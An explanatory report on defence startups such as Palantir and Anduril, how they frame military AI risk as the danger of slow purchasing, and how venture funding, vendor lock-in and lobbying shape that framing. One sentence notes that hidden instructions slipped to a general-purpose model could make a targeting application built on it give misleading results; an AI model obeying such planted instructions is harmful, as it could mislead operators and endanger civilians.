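# Defence startups and how governments define the risks of military AI

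## What are defence startups, and what does it mean to define a military AI risk?

A defence startup is a young company, usually funded by venture capital, that builds military products at its own expense and then tries to sell them to militaries. Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI in the United States and Helsing in Germany are among the best known. They sell drones and software for analysing battlefield data, and their executives also argue in public about how governments should buy and regulate these products. Any government that listens to them has to decide which danger its rules should prevent.

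The rules a government sets for military AI can depend on which harm its officials consider the main danger. For example, a defence ministry may want software to draw up lists of targets. If its officials worry most about a faulty list, such as one that shows an apartment block as a command post, they will demand tests on realistic data and a human check of every entry, and they will accept late delivery. If they worry most about a two-year purchasing delay during which an adversary starts using similar software, they will shorten the contract process and treat each extra review as a drawback.

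That first step is usually called framing, which means presenting a problem so that some causes and remedies stand out and others are easy to miss. Emile Ayoub, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a US policy institute, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that leading AI companies frame too much regulation as a national security liability (*The rise of the military-technology complex*, 2026). A framing can be accurate, and companies aren't the only ones who use it. A humanitarian organisation also frames the problem when it opens its case with a bombed school.

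### The four kinds of supplier

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI, sorts the companies that supply military AI into four categories according to how they do business.

Defence primes are the long-established main contractors, such as Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems. They hold multi-year contracts directly with governments and run the supply chains behind fighter aircraft, submarines and air defences. In the United States, two decades of mergers reduced more than 75 such firms to five, which now receive about a third of the money the Department of Defense commits to contracts each year. Primes have long built automated weapons. The Phalanx, a gun system that identifies, tracks and engages targets by fixed rules, dates from the 1970s, and Israel Aerospace Industries began work on the Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air and attacks radars, in the late 1980s.

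Startups share a category with neo-primes, startups that have grown large enough to lead major contracts. A prime contractor typically waits for a ministry to say what it wants before developing it, while a startup spends its investors' money on research first and then offers the ministry a finished product. Anduril's Lattice, Shield AI's Hivemind and Helsing's Altra all came to market as software that gathers and analyses data to support decisions in battle. Other companies specialise, such as Skydio in autonomous drones and Epirus in defences against drone swarms. A company that has already paid to develop its product needs a buyer soon, so it has a reason to dislike slow purchasing even when the delay is justified.

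Big technology companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, own the cloud services and data centres on which much military software runs. They were large suppliers before most of the startups had significant sales. Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed $53 billion in contracts with such firms between 2018 and 2022. Model providers make general-purpose AI models that others build into military systems. Most of them avoided military work at first. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Anthropic, which has historically prohibited certain military uses, announced a partnership later that year to supply models for military purposes.

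That partnership shows how the categories overlap, since it joined a model provider (Anthropic), a neo-prime (Palantir) and a big technology company (Amazon Web Services). Primes also enter the field by buying AI companies. Saab of Sweden acquired CrowdAI, an American computer-vision company, in 2023, and Safran of France acquired Preligens, which analyses satellite and other geographic data, in 2024.

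SIPRI describes the result as a stack with three layers: hardware and cloud infrastructure at the bottom, then AI models and the tools for training them, then the applications that soldiers use. A weakness in one layer can affect the layers above it. If an attacker can slip hidden instructions to a general-purpose model, a targeting application that another company has built on it may give misleading results. It is then far from obvious which company should have tested for the fault, and a government that wants someone to answer for safety has to decide.

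"Startup" is a poor description of Palantir. It was founded in 2003, with about $2 million of early money from In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the US intelligence agencies. It listed on the stock market in 2020 and became profitable in 2022. Its Maven software, which the US military uses for battlefield awareness and target recognition, is now a "program of record", which means it receives long-term funding from the Pentagon. SIPRI still places Palantir beside the startups because the categories follow business models, and Palantir is much younger than the primes and sells software and data products instead of ships or aircraft. "Neo-prime" is a more exact term. Palantir's platforms combine and display data using AI models from other firms, and building models is not its main focus.

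### Small in money, fast in growth

SIPRI's annual ranking of arms companies, which counts sales of military goods and services to military customers, is the best measure of the sector's size. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for the hundred largest at $766 billion, 7.7 per cent more than in 2024 after inflation. Anduril's arms revenue rose by 115 per cent and Palantir's by 67 per cent, the steepest increases in the ranking, according to Infobae's *Las ventas de los grandes fabricantes de armas alcanzan niveles récord* (2026). Both companies were new to the list. By comparison, the Czechoslovak Group, which makes land systems and has profited from rearmament in Europe, grew by 54 per cent.

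Growth of that kind is easier from a low base. The ten largest companies had combined arms revenue of $358 billion, an average of almost $36 billion each, and Lockheed Martin, the largest, must have earned more than that. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked for nine notable AI firms in the last fiscal year. This is less than a sixth of Lockheed Martin's arms revenue and about 0.6 per cent of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion. The comparison is rough, because Lockheed Martin also sells to other governments and some of the nine firms qualified only through a large stake in another supplier, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain.

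The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* found that Palantir and Anduril had increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors. By the center's analysis, Palantir's defence contract revenue grew by an average of 50 per cent a year over the past decade, and the Pentagon has paid it at least $1.4 billion since 2008. That minimum seems well below the actual total. The Spanish shipbuilder Navantia needed $1.7 billion in 2025 alone to rank 83rd on SIPRI's list, and Palantir is unlikely to have joined the list without a comparable figure for a single year.

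Investors are betting on future growth. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, is putting more than $1 billion into defence technology, and Chatham House describes an investment boom in "dual-use" AI, meaning AI with both civilian and military customers. The boom is hard to measure because money invested in a drone company may fund crop surveys or weapons. By revenue, these companies are still minor suppliers, so any unusual influence they have on policy can hardly come from their share of the budget.

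### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Arguments about the dangers of military AI mostly concern two kinds of system. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human, who makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Startups sell both. Palantir's Maven is a decision-support system, and Anduril makes autonomous weapons.

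SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* describes a decision support system called "Where's Daddy?", which Israeli forces reportedly use. It tracks mobile phones and alerts its operators when someone they have already chosen as a target is at a given place, but it does not fire weapons. The American Patriot air-defence missile system needs an operator to order each engagement in manual mode, but in "auto-fire" mode it engages the selected target by itself. Changing a setting therefore turns the same equipment into an autonomous weapon, and a rule that sorts products by type will not account for this.

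Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems cause harm in different ways. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nobody is hurt unless a human acts on it. Human review is a safeguard when the reviewer has the time and information to disagree. But people tend to over-trust automated recommendations, which researchers call automation bias, so an officer may approve whatever the screen shows. Autonomous weapons are used only once an attack is under way, whereas decision-support software can also help compile the target list, choose the munition, track the target and assess the damage afterwards. An error made while compiling the list can carry through all the later steps.

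Both kinds share the weaknesses of the AI inside them. They may fail in surroundings they were not designed for, an enemy can feed them false data, and their makers often cannot explain or predict a particular failure.

### The four parts of a risk definition

When a government calls something a risk, it takes a position, stated or not, on which harm it means, whose harm counts, how much harm is acceptable, and who must prove what to whom. Together, these positions make up a risk definition.

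Suppose a defence ministry wants 10,000 small, single-use attack drones, and a startup has them ready. Their software recognises military vehicles and completes the attack on its own if the radio link fails. Full trials would take eighteen months. The ministry can judge the purchase by its risk of use, which is the harm that comes from using military AI, such as misidentified civilians, malfunction or escalation. It can also consider the risk of delay, which is the harm expected from adopting military AI late or adopting too little of it, such as losing a war or failing to deter one.

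| Part of the definition | As a risk of use | As a risk of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | A drone destroys a civilian lorry that it took for an army truck | Troops have to fight without drones, or an adversary attacks because they have none |
| Whose harm? | Civilians near the front, and friendly troops within range | The country's own soldiers and the population behind them |
| What level is acceptable? | A maximum rate of mistaken identifications in realistic trials | A maximum number of months without the drones |
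| Who must prove what? | The startup must show that the drone meets the limit before the ministry buys it | Anyone who wants more trials must show that they are worth the wait |

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, because whoever bears it then loses. A ministry can measure mistaken identifications on a test range, though imperfectly. It cannot measure the harm from delay there, because that harm depends on a war that may never come. Officials who count only measured harms will therefore ignore delay, which is a serious mistake if the war does come. But if they require no proof that delay is harmful, anyone can override any objection by claiming urgency.

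An invented example shows how much then depends on judgement. Suppose that trials and the resulting corrections would cut the share of drones that hit a wrong target from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. In a war with 10,000 drone strikes, that would mean 100 mistaken strikes instead of 400. Suppose also that 2,000 more soldiers would die in a war fought without the drones, and that the chance of war is 1 per cent during the eighteen months of trials and 10 per cent in the years after. Buying at once, without the trials, then adds an expected 34 mistaken strikes (1 per cent of 400 plus 10 per cent of 300) and saves an expected 20 soldiers. If the chance of war during the trial period is 5 per cent instead, buying at once adds an expected 50 mistaken strikes and saves an expected 100 soldiers.

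The two results differ only in the estimated chance of war, which comes from intelligence analysts and politicians, not from tests of the drone. Even with an agreed estimate, the ministry would still have to decide how many of its own soldiers' lives must be saved to justify a mistaken strike on another country's civilians, which is a moral judgement about whose harm counts. The purchase might also change the chance of war. Trae Stephens, a cofounder of Anduril, argues that responsible investment in defence technology helps to deter unnecessary wars. If he is right, the early purchase is worth more than the calculation above suggests, but it is worth less if autonomous drones make an accidental clash more likely.

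Suppliers know things that a ministry needs to define the risks of military AI, such as how often the software fails when an enemy jams the signal. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) recognises that states have good reason to consult them, but also warns of capture, in which public policy drifts towards the interests of the industry it governs. A company that reports the failure rate may also have views on what rate is acceptable and who should have to prove it, but its engineers have no special authority on those questions.

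### Holding both risks at once

The two risks partly overlap. Christian Brose, now Anduril's chief strategy officer, wrote in a 2020 book about American service members who juggled a dozen chat windows and copied information from one machine to another by hand, which is slow and invites mistakes. If new software makes fewer mistakes than tired people do, adopting it late leads to more deaths among civilians as well as soldiers. SIPRI also records a suggestion that decision-support systems could improve estimates of civilian damage before an attack, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure. This is probably the best argument for speed that a critic of military AI could accept. But it depends on the new system actually being more accurate, which has to be shown in the kind of trials that a hurried buyer is tempted to skip.

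A government can fear both harms without contradiction. Frank Kendall, who spent decades at the Pentagon under both parties, holds that armed forces will adopt any technology that gives them an advantage, and that the task is to manage it and keep the laws of war in force. SIPRI has recommended that states adapt their purchasing procedures to carry out their commitments on responsible military AI, and that they publish clear expectations for suppliers. The imagined ministry could do something similar by taking the drones now with the autonomous mode locked, using them under human control, and unlocking the mode once the trials are complete.

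Such compromises reduce the conflict but don't remove it, because an enemy who jams the radio link makes the locked drones useless. Eventually, a delivery will be due before the test results are ready. Even a policy that names both harms must then rank them, either by delaying the delivery until the results arrive or by delivering without them.

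## What do defence startups say the risks are, and why?

Executives at most defence startups warn mainly that the United States and its allies will lose a war, or fail to prevent one, because their armed forces buy new technology too slowly. They say much less about misidentified civilians or faulty software, and when they do mention these risks, they usually present AI as the solution.

In *Startups Envisioning Algorithmic Warfare*, Nadibaidze (2025) used public sources and interviews with experts to study how six American military AI companies talk about their work. She found three main themes. The companies present AI as an answer to the complexity of war, promote it as a deterrent against America's rivals, and call for changes in how the Pentagon buys equipment.

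The themes fit together. If war produces more information than people can handle, armed forces need AI to make sense of it, and an enemy who sees that they have AI may hesitate to attack. On this view, slow purchasing rules are themselves a danger. Nadibaidze argues that venture-funded companies talk this way partly because they have a financial reason to. The six companies she studied are all American, though, and what executives say in public may differ from what their engineers tell customers in private.

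### War in the promotional videos

The companies make some of their claims about war in promotional videos. In *Demonstrating the Future of War*, Vanderborght and Nadibaidze describe their research on such videos from Palantir and Anduril, which they call virtual military demonstrations. A gun maker can fire its product on a range, but software offers little to see, so software companies mix real footage with animation.

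The two researchers focused on Palantir's video for TITAN, a vehicle that gathers intelligence and helps soldiers choose targets, and Anduril's video for Lattice. They asked the same questions of both videos, such as who appears, what the surroundings look like and whether anyone mentions an adversary. They also looked at other videos, interviews, opinion pieces and trade fair reports. They interpreted themes and did not count how often something appeared.

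The US Army awarded Palantir about $178 million in March 2024 to develop TITAN. In a video about TITAN, a Palantir engineer promises faster sensing and more accurate targeting while the screen shows desert, woodland, tundra and a ruined city, all empty of people. The video then shows the software from its operator's point of view, with maps, satellite images and a cursor moving between tabs as the system finds and tracks targets.

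In an eight-minute film by Anduril, Christian Brose, the company's chief strategy officer, opens by warning that America is losing its ability to deter a war between great powers, and ends by telling viewers that they don't have much time. He proposes "affordable mass", meaning very large numbers of cheap, expendable machines that software coordinates. The film shows empty seas and mountains, and animated aircraft hunting a red dot. A former Navy fighter pilot who now works for Anduril explains that groups of robotic systems can carry out a mission under human supervision. The only supervision the film shows is an officer at a desk with a laptop.

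No civilians appear in either film, and nothing malfunctions or hits the wrong target. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze argue that such films let companies claim "epistemic authority" over future war, the standing to tell others what is true about it. The engineer knows the software and the pilot has flown combat aircraft, but the animation shows a war in which the product always works. Viewers may then trust the company on how to win wars, which is a different subject from software or flying. This effect on viewers is the least certain part of the argument, because the researchers analysed only the films.

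Promotional material is also limited evidence of what a company believes. Advertisements for any product leave out failures, so leaving out risks doesn't show that a company thinks there are none. In Asia Times, the political theorist Elke Schwarz quotes Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, calling himself a propagandist. Testimony and manifestos are better evidence because their writers have room to discuss harm if they think it matters.

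### The argument from lost deterrence

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has given the most complete statement of the startups' case. In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (2025), he said that the American system for buying weapons was broken just when the country needed it to deter its enemies. He attached *The Defense Reformation*, a treatise he had published in October 2024, with eighteen theses in imitation of Martin Luther.

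Sankar claims that the West has already lost deterrence, citing Russia's annexation of Crimea, China's military bases in the South China Sea and the wars that followed in Ukraine and the Middle East. He argues that lasting deterrence depends on the ability to keep producing weapons, because a large war would empty a stockpile. In Ukraine, he writes, ten weeks of fighting used up ten years of production. By his account, the United States would have only days' worth of ammunition in a major war and needs a decade or two to deliver a new weapon system in quantity.

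Sankar blames the Pentagon's position as the only buyer, a monopsony. Before the Berlin Wall fell, companies that did little besides defence received 6 per cent of spending on major weapons, and the rest went to firms that also had civilian businesses, such as Chrysler and Ford. Companies that specialise in defence now receive 86 per cent. He dates this change to a Pentagon dinner in 1993, where officials told contractors that not all of them would survive the cuts after the Cold War. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, accounts of how the Pentagon lost its spirit of innovation often begin with this dinner.

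His remedy is competition, including inside the government. He wants rival programmes to work on the same problem. He wants regional commanders, who use the weapons, to control perhaps 5 per cent of the budget so that the services, which buy the weapons, have to listen to them. He also wants officials to be able to move money between projects within two months instead of two years.

The argument about production is persuasive, but it is mostly about shells, ships and factories. A government could agree with all of it and still insist on long trials for software that picks targets. Sankar's position is hard to reconcile with such trials, because he writes that winning is the only requirement and that nothing costs more than losing. None of his eighteen theses deals with the harm a weapon might do to the wrong people. The omission is understandable because his subject is purchasing, but that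 is also when a ministry decides how much testing to demand.

Anduril's manifesto, *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy* (2022), explains more carefully why the rules are slow. Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022) reproduces its account of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who rebuilt the Pentagon's budgeting in the early 1960s. Slow, orderly planning made sense then because McNamara wanted predictable spending and didn't expect the Soviet Union to surprise America with new technology. Anduril thinks China can innovate quickly, so the same planning now carries a new risk.

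One of their proposals is to replace contests between written bids with contests between working products, and to give the winner a meaningful contract. This is one of the few areas where speed and caution could support each other. Unlike a written bid, a contest between real drones can measure how often each one attacks the wrong vehicle, if the judges decide to count such mistakes.

Other Anduril executives have made the argument to Congress. Brian Schimpf, the company's chief executive, said in *Statement of Brian Schimpf* (2023) that a drone with a remote pilot may need a crew of a dozen and that AI could reverse the ratio. In December 2024 Brose told the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that America might be ready for the first day of a great-power war but not for the thirtieth.

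### China, precision and the cost of abstaining

China is the rival in nearly all of these texts. In a TED talk in April 2025, Luckey asked his audience to imagine a surprise attack on Taiwan in which American forces respond and run short of weapons. He then described the same war fought with fleets of autonomous machines controlled by Lattice, software that he said could "deploy millions of weapons without risking millions of lives". He argued that if America showed it could win such a war, it would deter China from starting one.

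Others make the same point more bluntly. Brandon Tseng, a cofounder of Shield AI, compared China to Netflix and the American military to Blockbuster, the video-rental chain that went bankrupt as Netflix grew. A team inside Anduril has used the slogan "China 27", meaning that it disregards any weapon that would not be ready for a war with China by 2027. Investors use the scenario too. *American Dynamism 50*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, lists companies and explains how several of them could help in a war over Taiwan. The firm has invested in some of the listed companies, including Anduril and Shield AI.

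Schwarz (2025), in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, objects that the companies treat an imminent Chinese threat as a fact. She notes that China spends much less on its armed forces than the United States, and cites analysts who consider China weaker than the companies suggest. She adds that some prominent investors in American defence have also invested in China, including in products for the Chinese military.

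Total spending doesn't settle the question, because a war over Taiwan would take place near China's coast, and American forces would have to cross an ocean to reach it. The companies' evidence doesn't settle it either. Sankar told senators that Xi Jinping has instructed his forces to be ready to invade Taiwan before the end of the decade, but that doesn't mean Xi has decided to attack, and the companies' engineers have no special insight into whether he will. Even if China never attacks, the question may stay open, because Anduril could credit its weapons and a sceptic could reply that no attack was coming.

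Luckey's moral argument is harder to dismiss. He accepts that AI in war raises serious ethical questions, but says that if the United States does not lead, authoritarian states will, without concern for its ethical norms. He sees no moral high ground in refusing to use the technology. If a democracy gave up AI weapons, its soldiers and civilians would still face enemies that have them. A democracy that keeps them at least has courts and newspapers that can expose abuses.

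This is a strong argument against abstaining, but a country that builds autonomous weapons can still spend eighteen months testing them. To argue against the tests, Luckey would need to show that a rival could gain a decisive advantage in that time, which depends on the weapon and the rival. An official in Beijing who believes that America will build these weapons anyway has the same reason to hurry, so each side can confirm the other's fears by hurrying.

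Luckey also claims that AI increases precision and reduces harm to civilians. AI could do this by guiding a weapon more accurately to the point its operator chose, or by helping the operator choose better, for instance by spotting that a building is a school. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other, since an accurate missile can still hit a house that the operator chose by mistake. Precision may also lead to more attacks. If AI halves the share of strikes that are mistaken, but an army carries out four times as many because they are easier, the number of mistakes doubles.

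Vanderborght and Nadibaidze add a legal objection. Under the laws of war, a commander must judge whether an attack's expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with its military advantage. Better data can improve the estimate of harm, but someone still has to decide what is excessive, and they may give that decision less thought as the software gets faster. So even if Luckey is right about precision, a good accuracy score is not enough to show that a system makes attacks lawful.

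Palantir's leaders go further and describe military work as a duty. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that joining innovation to the nation's aims would protect the legitimacy of democracy. In April 2026 the company posted a summary of the book and wrote that Silicon Valley owes the country "a moral debt" and that its engineers have an obligation to take part in national defence. The magazine Reason (2026) objected that this sounds like a demand for technology companies to do the state's bidding out of gratitude. Karp has also called the makers of military AI "the peace activists", because he believes their weapons prevent wars.

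### Where the companies differ

These companies agree that delay is dangerous, but they disagree about what is in short supply. Anduril makes drones and other machines as well as software, and its executives mostly warn that militaries have too few weapons and that those weapons are too expensive to lose. Palantir sells software, which Sankar has called the most important weapon system. A ministry that followed Anduril's advice would open factories first, while one that followed Palantir's would probably start by connecting the data it already has.

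They also differ on how far to trust the government with technical standards. Anduril's manifesto supports open protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging data between products, and accepts that the government might define them. Sankar agrees that products must work together from the start, but he argues that officials can't design the overall system in advance. He would let companies compete until a workable design emerges. He compares the Pentagon's plans to McNamara's policy of fixing every requirement before work began, which he blames for the failures of the F-111 combat aircraft and the C-5A transport.

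Companies also differ in tone. Shield AI's slogan is "the greatest victory requires no war", whereas Palantir has adopted "The Primacy of Winning". In *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, Schwarz (2026) acknowledges that some defence investors promote conflict more than others. She holds a small group of American firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, and the neo-primes connected with them mostly responsible.

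It is less clear how European startups describe the risks. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze list Helsing, Tekever and Quantum Systems among the startups that produce promotional material comparable to Anduril's, but they analyse only the two American companies in detail. Helsing and Anduril share an investor, General Catalyst. That may encourage similar language, but it does not prove that Helsing's leaders define risk as Luckey does.

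### How venture capital rewards urgency

Schwarz's explanation for this urgency begins with how venture capital works. A venture capital firm collects money from investors such as pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals, and buys shares in young companies too risky for a bank loan. It usually has about ten years to sell those shares, either on the stock market or to a larger company. The managers take an annual fee of 2 or 3 per cent and keep 20 to 30 per cent of the gains.

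Most of the companies that venture funds invest in produce disappointing returns. Schwarz cites an estimate that 6 per cent of deals produce 60 per cent of the returns, and says that most funds aim to give back three to five times what they invested. For example, a fund that put $5 million into each of 20 companies would need to get back $300 million to triple its money, and most of that would have to come from a few companies.

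| Result | Companies | Invested | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 10 | $50 million | $0 |
| Money back | 7 | $35 million | $35 million |
| Success | 3 | $15 million | $265 million needed |
| Whole fund | 20 | $100 million | $300 million |

Each of the three successes must return about $88 million, nearly 18 times the stake. If two of them return only five times the stake, the last one has to return $215 million, or 43 times. Fees would raise these figures. The managers can't know which companies will succeed, so they want all 20 to try for enormous growth. A company that sells a well-tested product to a few customers at a modest profit may be a good business, but it wouldn't return enough for this fund.

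To produce such returns, a company needs high revenue, or at least a convincing prospect of it. Dan Berkenstock and Helen Phillips give an example in a guide for founders from the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University. A $300 million fund expects to own a tenth of a company at the time of sale, when the company will be valued at ten times its annual revenue. For that one investment to earn back the whole fund, the company must be worth $3 billion, so it needs annual revenue of $300 million within five to ten years.

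Berkenstock and Phillips, in *The Defense Tech Playbook*, estimate that a new idea takes more than four years to become a Pentagon contract, because the armed services, the White House and Congress must each approve the spending. Startups usually have to raise money again every 12 to 24 months, so a company may need two to four rounds of funding before it earns significant military revenue. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, receives roughly 1,500 proposals a year and awards about 100 contracts for prototypes and 15 for production.

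During those years the founders have to persuade investors that demand is coming. A credible threat of war with China helps, because it suggests that the Pentagon will soon have to buy. Faster purchasing rules help even more directly, by bringing the first large contract closer to the next funding round. Schwarz quotes two early leaders of the Defense Innovation Unit, Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, who wrote that no chief executive who needs revenue before the next round can wait two years for a contract. This is unusually good evidence for her argument, because Shah and Kirchhoff favour the startups.

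She also concludes that a startup has little financial reason to tone down its warnings. Its investors profit when its valuation rises, and it can rise because a crisis seems plausible. They may sell their shares before anyone finds out whether the crisis was real, so they can profit as much from a mistaken warning as from a correct one.

Anduril's valuation depends heavily on expected growth. Schwarz puts it at $14 billion in 2024, and Robotics Press' *Anduril* puts it at $61 billion in May 2026, nearly 28 times the company's 2025 revenue of $2.2 billion. At the ten-to-one ratio that Berkenstock and Phillips use, Anduril would need annual sales of about $6.1 billion to justify that valuation. It could get there, since its arms revenue more than doubled in 2025 and two more years of similar growth would be enough. Rumage (2026), in *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*,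 also reports an American military deal that could reach $20 billion. But the valuation makes sense only if governments keep buying much more each year.

Schwarz's account shows that the startups' confidence is poor evidence by itself, because they have a reason to sound certain whether or not they are right. But an incentive to exaggerate doesn't prove that any of them is exaggerating. Schwarz allows that some of their predictions may come true, that defence purchasing might benefit from more agility, and that some founders may have good intentions. She also doesn't measure whether startups promise more than the primes, which have products to advertise too.

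### Subscription software and vendor lock-in

The startups' business model can make an army dependent on its supplier, a danger that their warnings about delay leave out. When an army buys a truck, it owns the truck and can often hire someone else to repair it. With much modern software, the customer pays a regular fee for access, while the supplier keeps the code and provides the updates. Anduril's manifesto recommends that the Pentagon accept these "as-a-service" contracts.

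The arrangement can benefit the army because software needs constant correction, especially when an enemy keeps changing tactics, and a supplier that wants its contract renewed has a reason to keep improving the product. Over time, however, the army trains its staff on the system, connects other equipment to it and stores its data in the supplier's format. Each step makes the software more useful but also more expensive to replace. This can lead to vendor lock-in, where the army depends on one supplier because switching would be too expensive or technically difficult.

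Suppose a ministry pays $10 million a year for targeting software and a rival offers an equally good product for $7 million. Moving the data, retraining staff and running both systems side by side would cost $20 million. Over five years, switching would cost $55 million and staying would cost $50 million, so the ministry stays. The supplier could raise its price to just under $11 million a year and still cost less than switching.

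Lock-in also affects safety. If the ministry discovers that the software often mistakes ambulances for military vehicles, it can demand a correction, but it has little leverage because switching suppliers is difficult. If the supplier owns the code, the ministry may also be unable to inspect the fault for itself. Schwarz is especially worried about calls, including one Sankar co-wrote, for the military to relax its demands to own the intellectual property in the products it buys. She thinks a supplier could hold a government to ransom in the worst case.

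The danger grows when the product is a platform, a system that many other products connect to. Jasper van der Kist (2025), in *Platforms on the Frontline*, traces how this model spread from civilian technology into defence. Palantir wrote in its 2020 stock market listing documents that it was working towards becoming "the central operating system for all US defense programs". Schwarz, in *Unicorns for Uniforms*, sees such ambitions as a bid for monopoly, which would let a company keep charging high prices and so justify a high valuation. Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025), in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, warn that governments' growing reliance on private defence firms is eroding national sovereignty and accountability.

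Sankar calls the fear that companies will switch off their products in wartime a tired excuse for keeping commercial firms out. He argues that governments can write contracts that guarantee continued service, as private customers already do. He also says that the only companies that ever tried to own the government's data were the older suppliers of weapon platforms, whose research the government had paid for. He has a point about these suppliers, since an air force that buys a fighter may depend on its maker for decades.

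A contract can forbid a supplier from cutting off service, but it gives the buyer less protection against a higher price at renewal or the years it may take to switch systems. As a more practical protection, Anduril's manifesto proposes that buyers insist on open protocols, so that a rival's product can connect to the same equipment. It accepts that the government needs more control over data rights in large programmes than in small ones, but it advises officials to weigh what those rights cost, because a supplier that gives up its code will probably charge more or decline to bid.

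### Whose money, and whose risk?

The startups' best answer to Schwarz is that the older system has worse incentives. A prime often works under a cost-plus contract, in which the government covers its expenses and adds a fee. Sankar accepts that this may be the right way to buy an aircraft carrier, but thinks it is wrong for 95 per cent of purchases because the contractor gains nothing by finishing sooner or more cheaply. He contrasts this with SpaceX, which developed a rocket for $400 million when NASA had estimated $4 billion. The government also reimburses part of the primes' own research, so taxpayers pay for experiments that fail, while a startup's failures are paid for by its investors.

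According to an essay from inside Anduril in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, defence companies spend 1 to 4 per cent of their revenue on their own research, compared with 10 to 20 per cent at big technology companies. The essay also reports that nearly two-thirds of contracts for major American weapons attract a single bidder. A company in that position has little to fear from delay and may even benefit if officials treat every new competitor as a danger. Primes therefore have their own financial reasons to prefer one definition of risk over another.

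The claim that startups use their own money is largely, but not completely, true. In the National Association of Manufacturers' *How Anduril Is Transforming Defense Technology*, Anduril says that it put in $75 million of its own money and the government put in $14.3 million, or about 16 per cent of the total. ASDNews' *Anduril expands rocket motor production* (2026) reports further government money for Anduril's rocket-motor factory in Mississippi. Berkenstock and Phillips advise founders to look for their first military revenue in the Pentagon's research budget, which exceeds $150 billion a year.

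SpaceX may also be a misleading example. Berkenstock and Phillips left it and Anduril out of their figures for a typical defence startup because both had raised so much money. Most new companies will never cut costs tenfold, and a government that changes its rules for the few that might will also buy from the rest.

Private funding protects taxpayers from some expensive failures and gives engineers a reason to finish, but it does much less to protect people near the fighting. An investor who puts $5 million into a drone company can lose no more than that. If the drone's software misidentifies a bus as an army truck, the passengers bear the loss, whether a venture capital fund or the Pentagon paid for the software.

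## How do their views reach governments?

*Mapping the Military Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026), by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI, describes how suppliers try to influence governments. The companies seek access to officials and to the forums where states discuss rules, promote narratives about war and technology, and use lawsuits and contract terms. Startups, prime contractors, big technology companies and model providers all do these things, according to Valori's *IA militare e lobbying*, an Italian summary of the report. Companies have the most influence in their own capitals, where they have closer contact with officials than at international talks.

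A company may win only a government's attention, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify. It may also get its wording into a law or strategy, or secure a decision such as a contract. Public records often show that companies got attention, but they rarely show that a government would have written or decided something else if the company had stayed silent.

### What lobbying reports can and can't show

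Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report every quarter how much they spend and on which topics. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that analyses these reports, found that dozens of AI-focused defence companies spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Defense Daily reports that their spending rose by more than 60 per cent in a year, while spending by prime contractors such as Lockheed Martin stayed flat.

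The largest defence contractors still spend far more on lobbying than the startups, whose total works out at roughly $3.3 million a quarter. The eight largest spent $19.68 million in the second quarter of 2026, about six times as much, and Lockheed Martin alone spent $4.18 million, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, which republishes an OpenSecrets analysis, reports that in 2025 Lockheed Martin spent $15.7 million, Shield AI $1.4 million and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, $1.2 million. Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, raised its spending from $550,000 to $910,000 in a year.

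A small lobbying budget may achieve more when a company has only a few aims. The startups concentrate on the Armed Services and Appropriations committees, which write the Pentagon's laws and budget, and on the agencies most likely to pay for trials of their products. Applied Intuition lobbied on defence spending bills and for the Navy and Air Force to deploy autonomous systems. Torch.ai, a data company, lobbied on the AI provisions of the annual law that authorises the Pentagon's activities. Lockheed Martin, by contrast, listed AI in the same lobbying entry as hypersonic missiles and the F-35 fighter.

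Most of these entries are about money and programmes, and they reveal little about how a company wants the government to define risk. Shield AI reported lobbying on "autonomy technology for maneuver policies", but it could have wanted looser testing rules, clearer ones, or something else. Companies don't have to report what they asked for in a meeting, which official they met, or whether the official agreed. They also give a single total for all their lobbying, so outsiders can't tell how much of Lockheed Martin's $15.7 million related to AI.

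The law also exempts some of the most visible contacts. Testimony before a congressional committee doesn't count as lobbying, and neither does advice given as a member of a federal advisory committee. Shyam Sankar's appearance before senators therefore added nothing to Palantir's lobbying total.

Counts of lobbyists have a similar weakness. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI issues. The group argues that this surge has throttled federal regulation, but its count includes lobbying on data centres and driverless cars. The count also can't show what Congress would have passed without the lobbyists, and Congress often fails to pass laws for other reasons.

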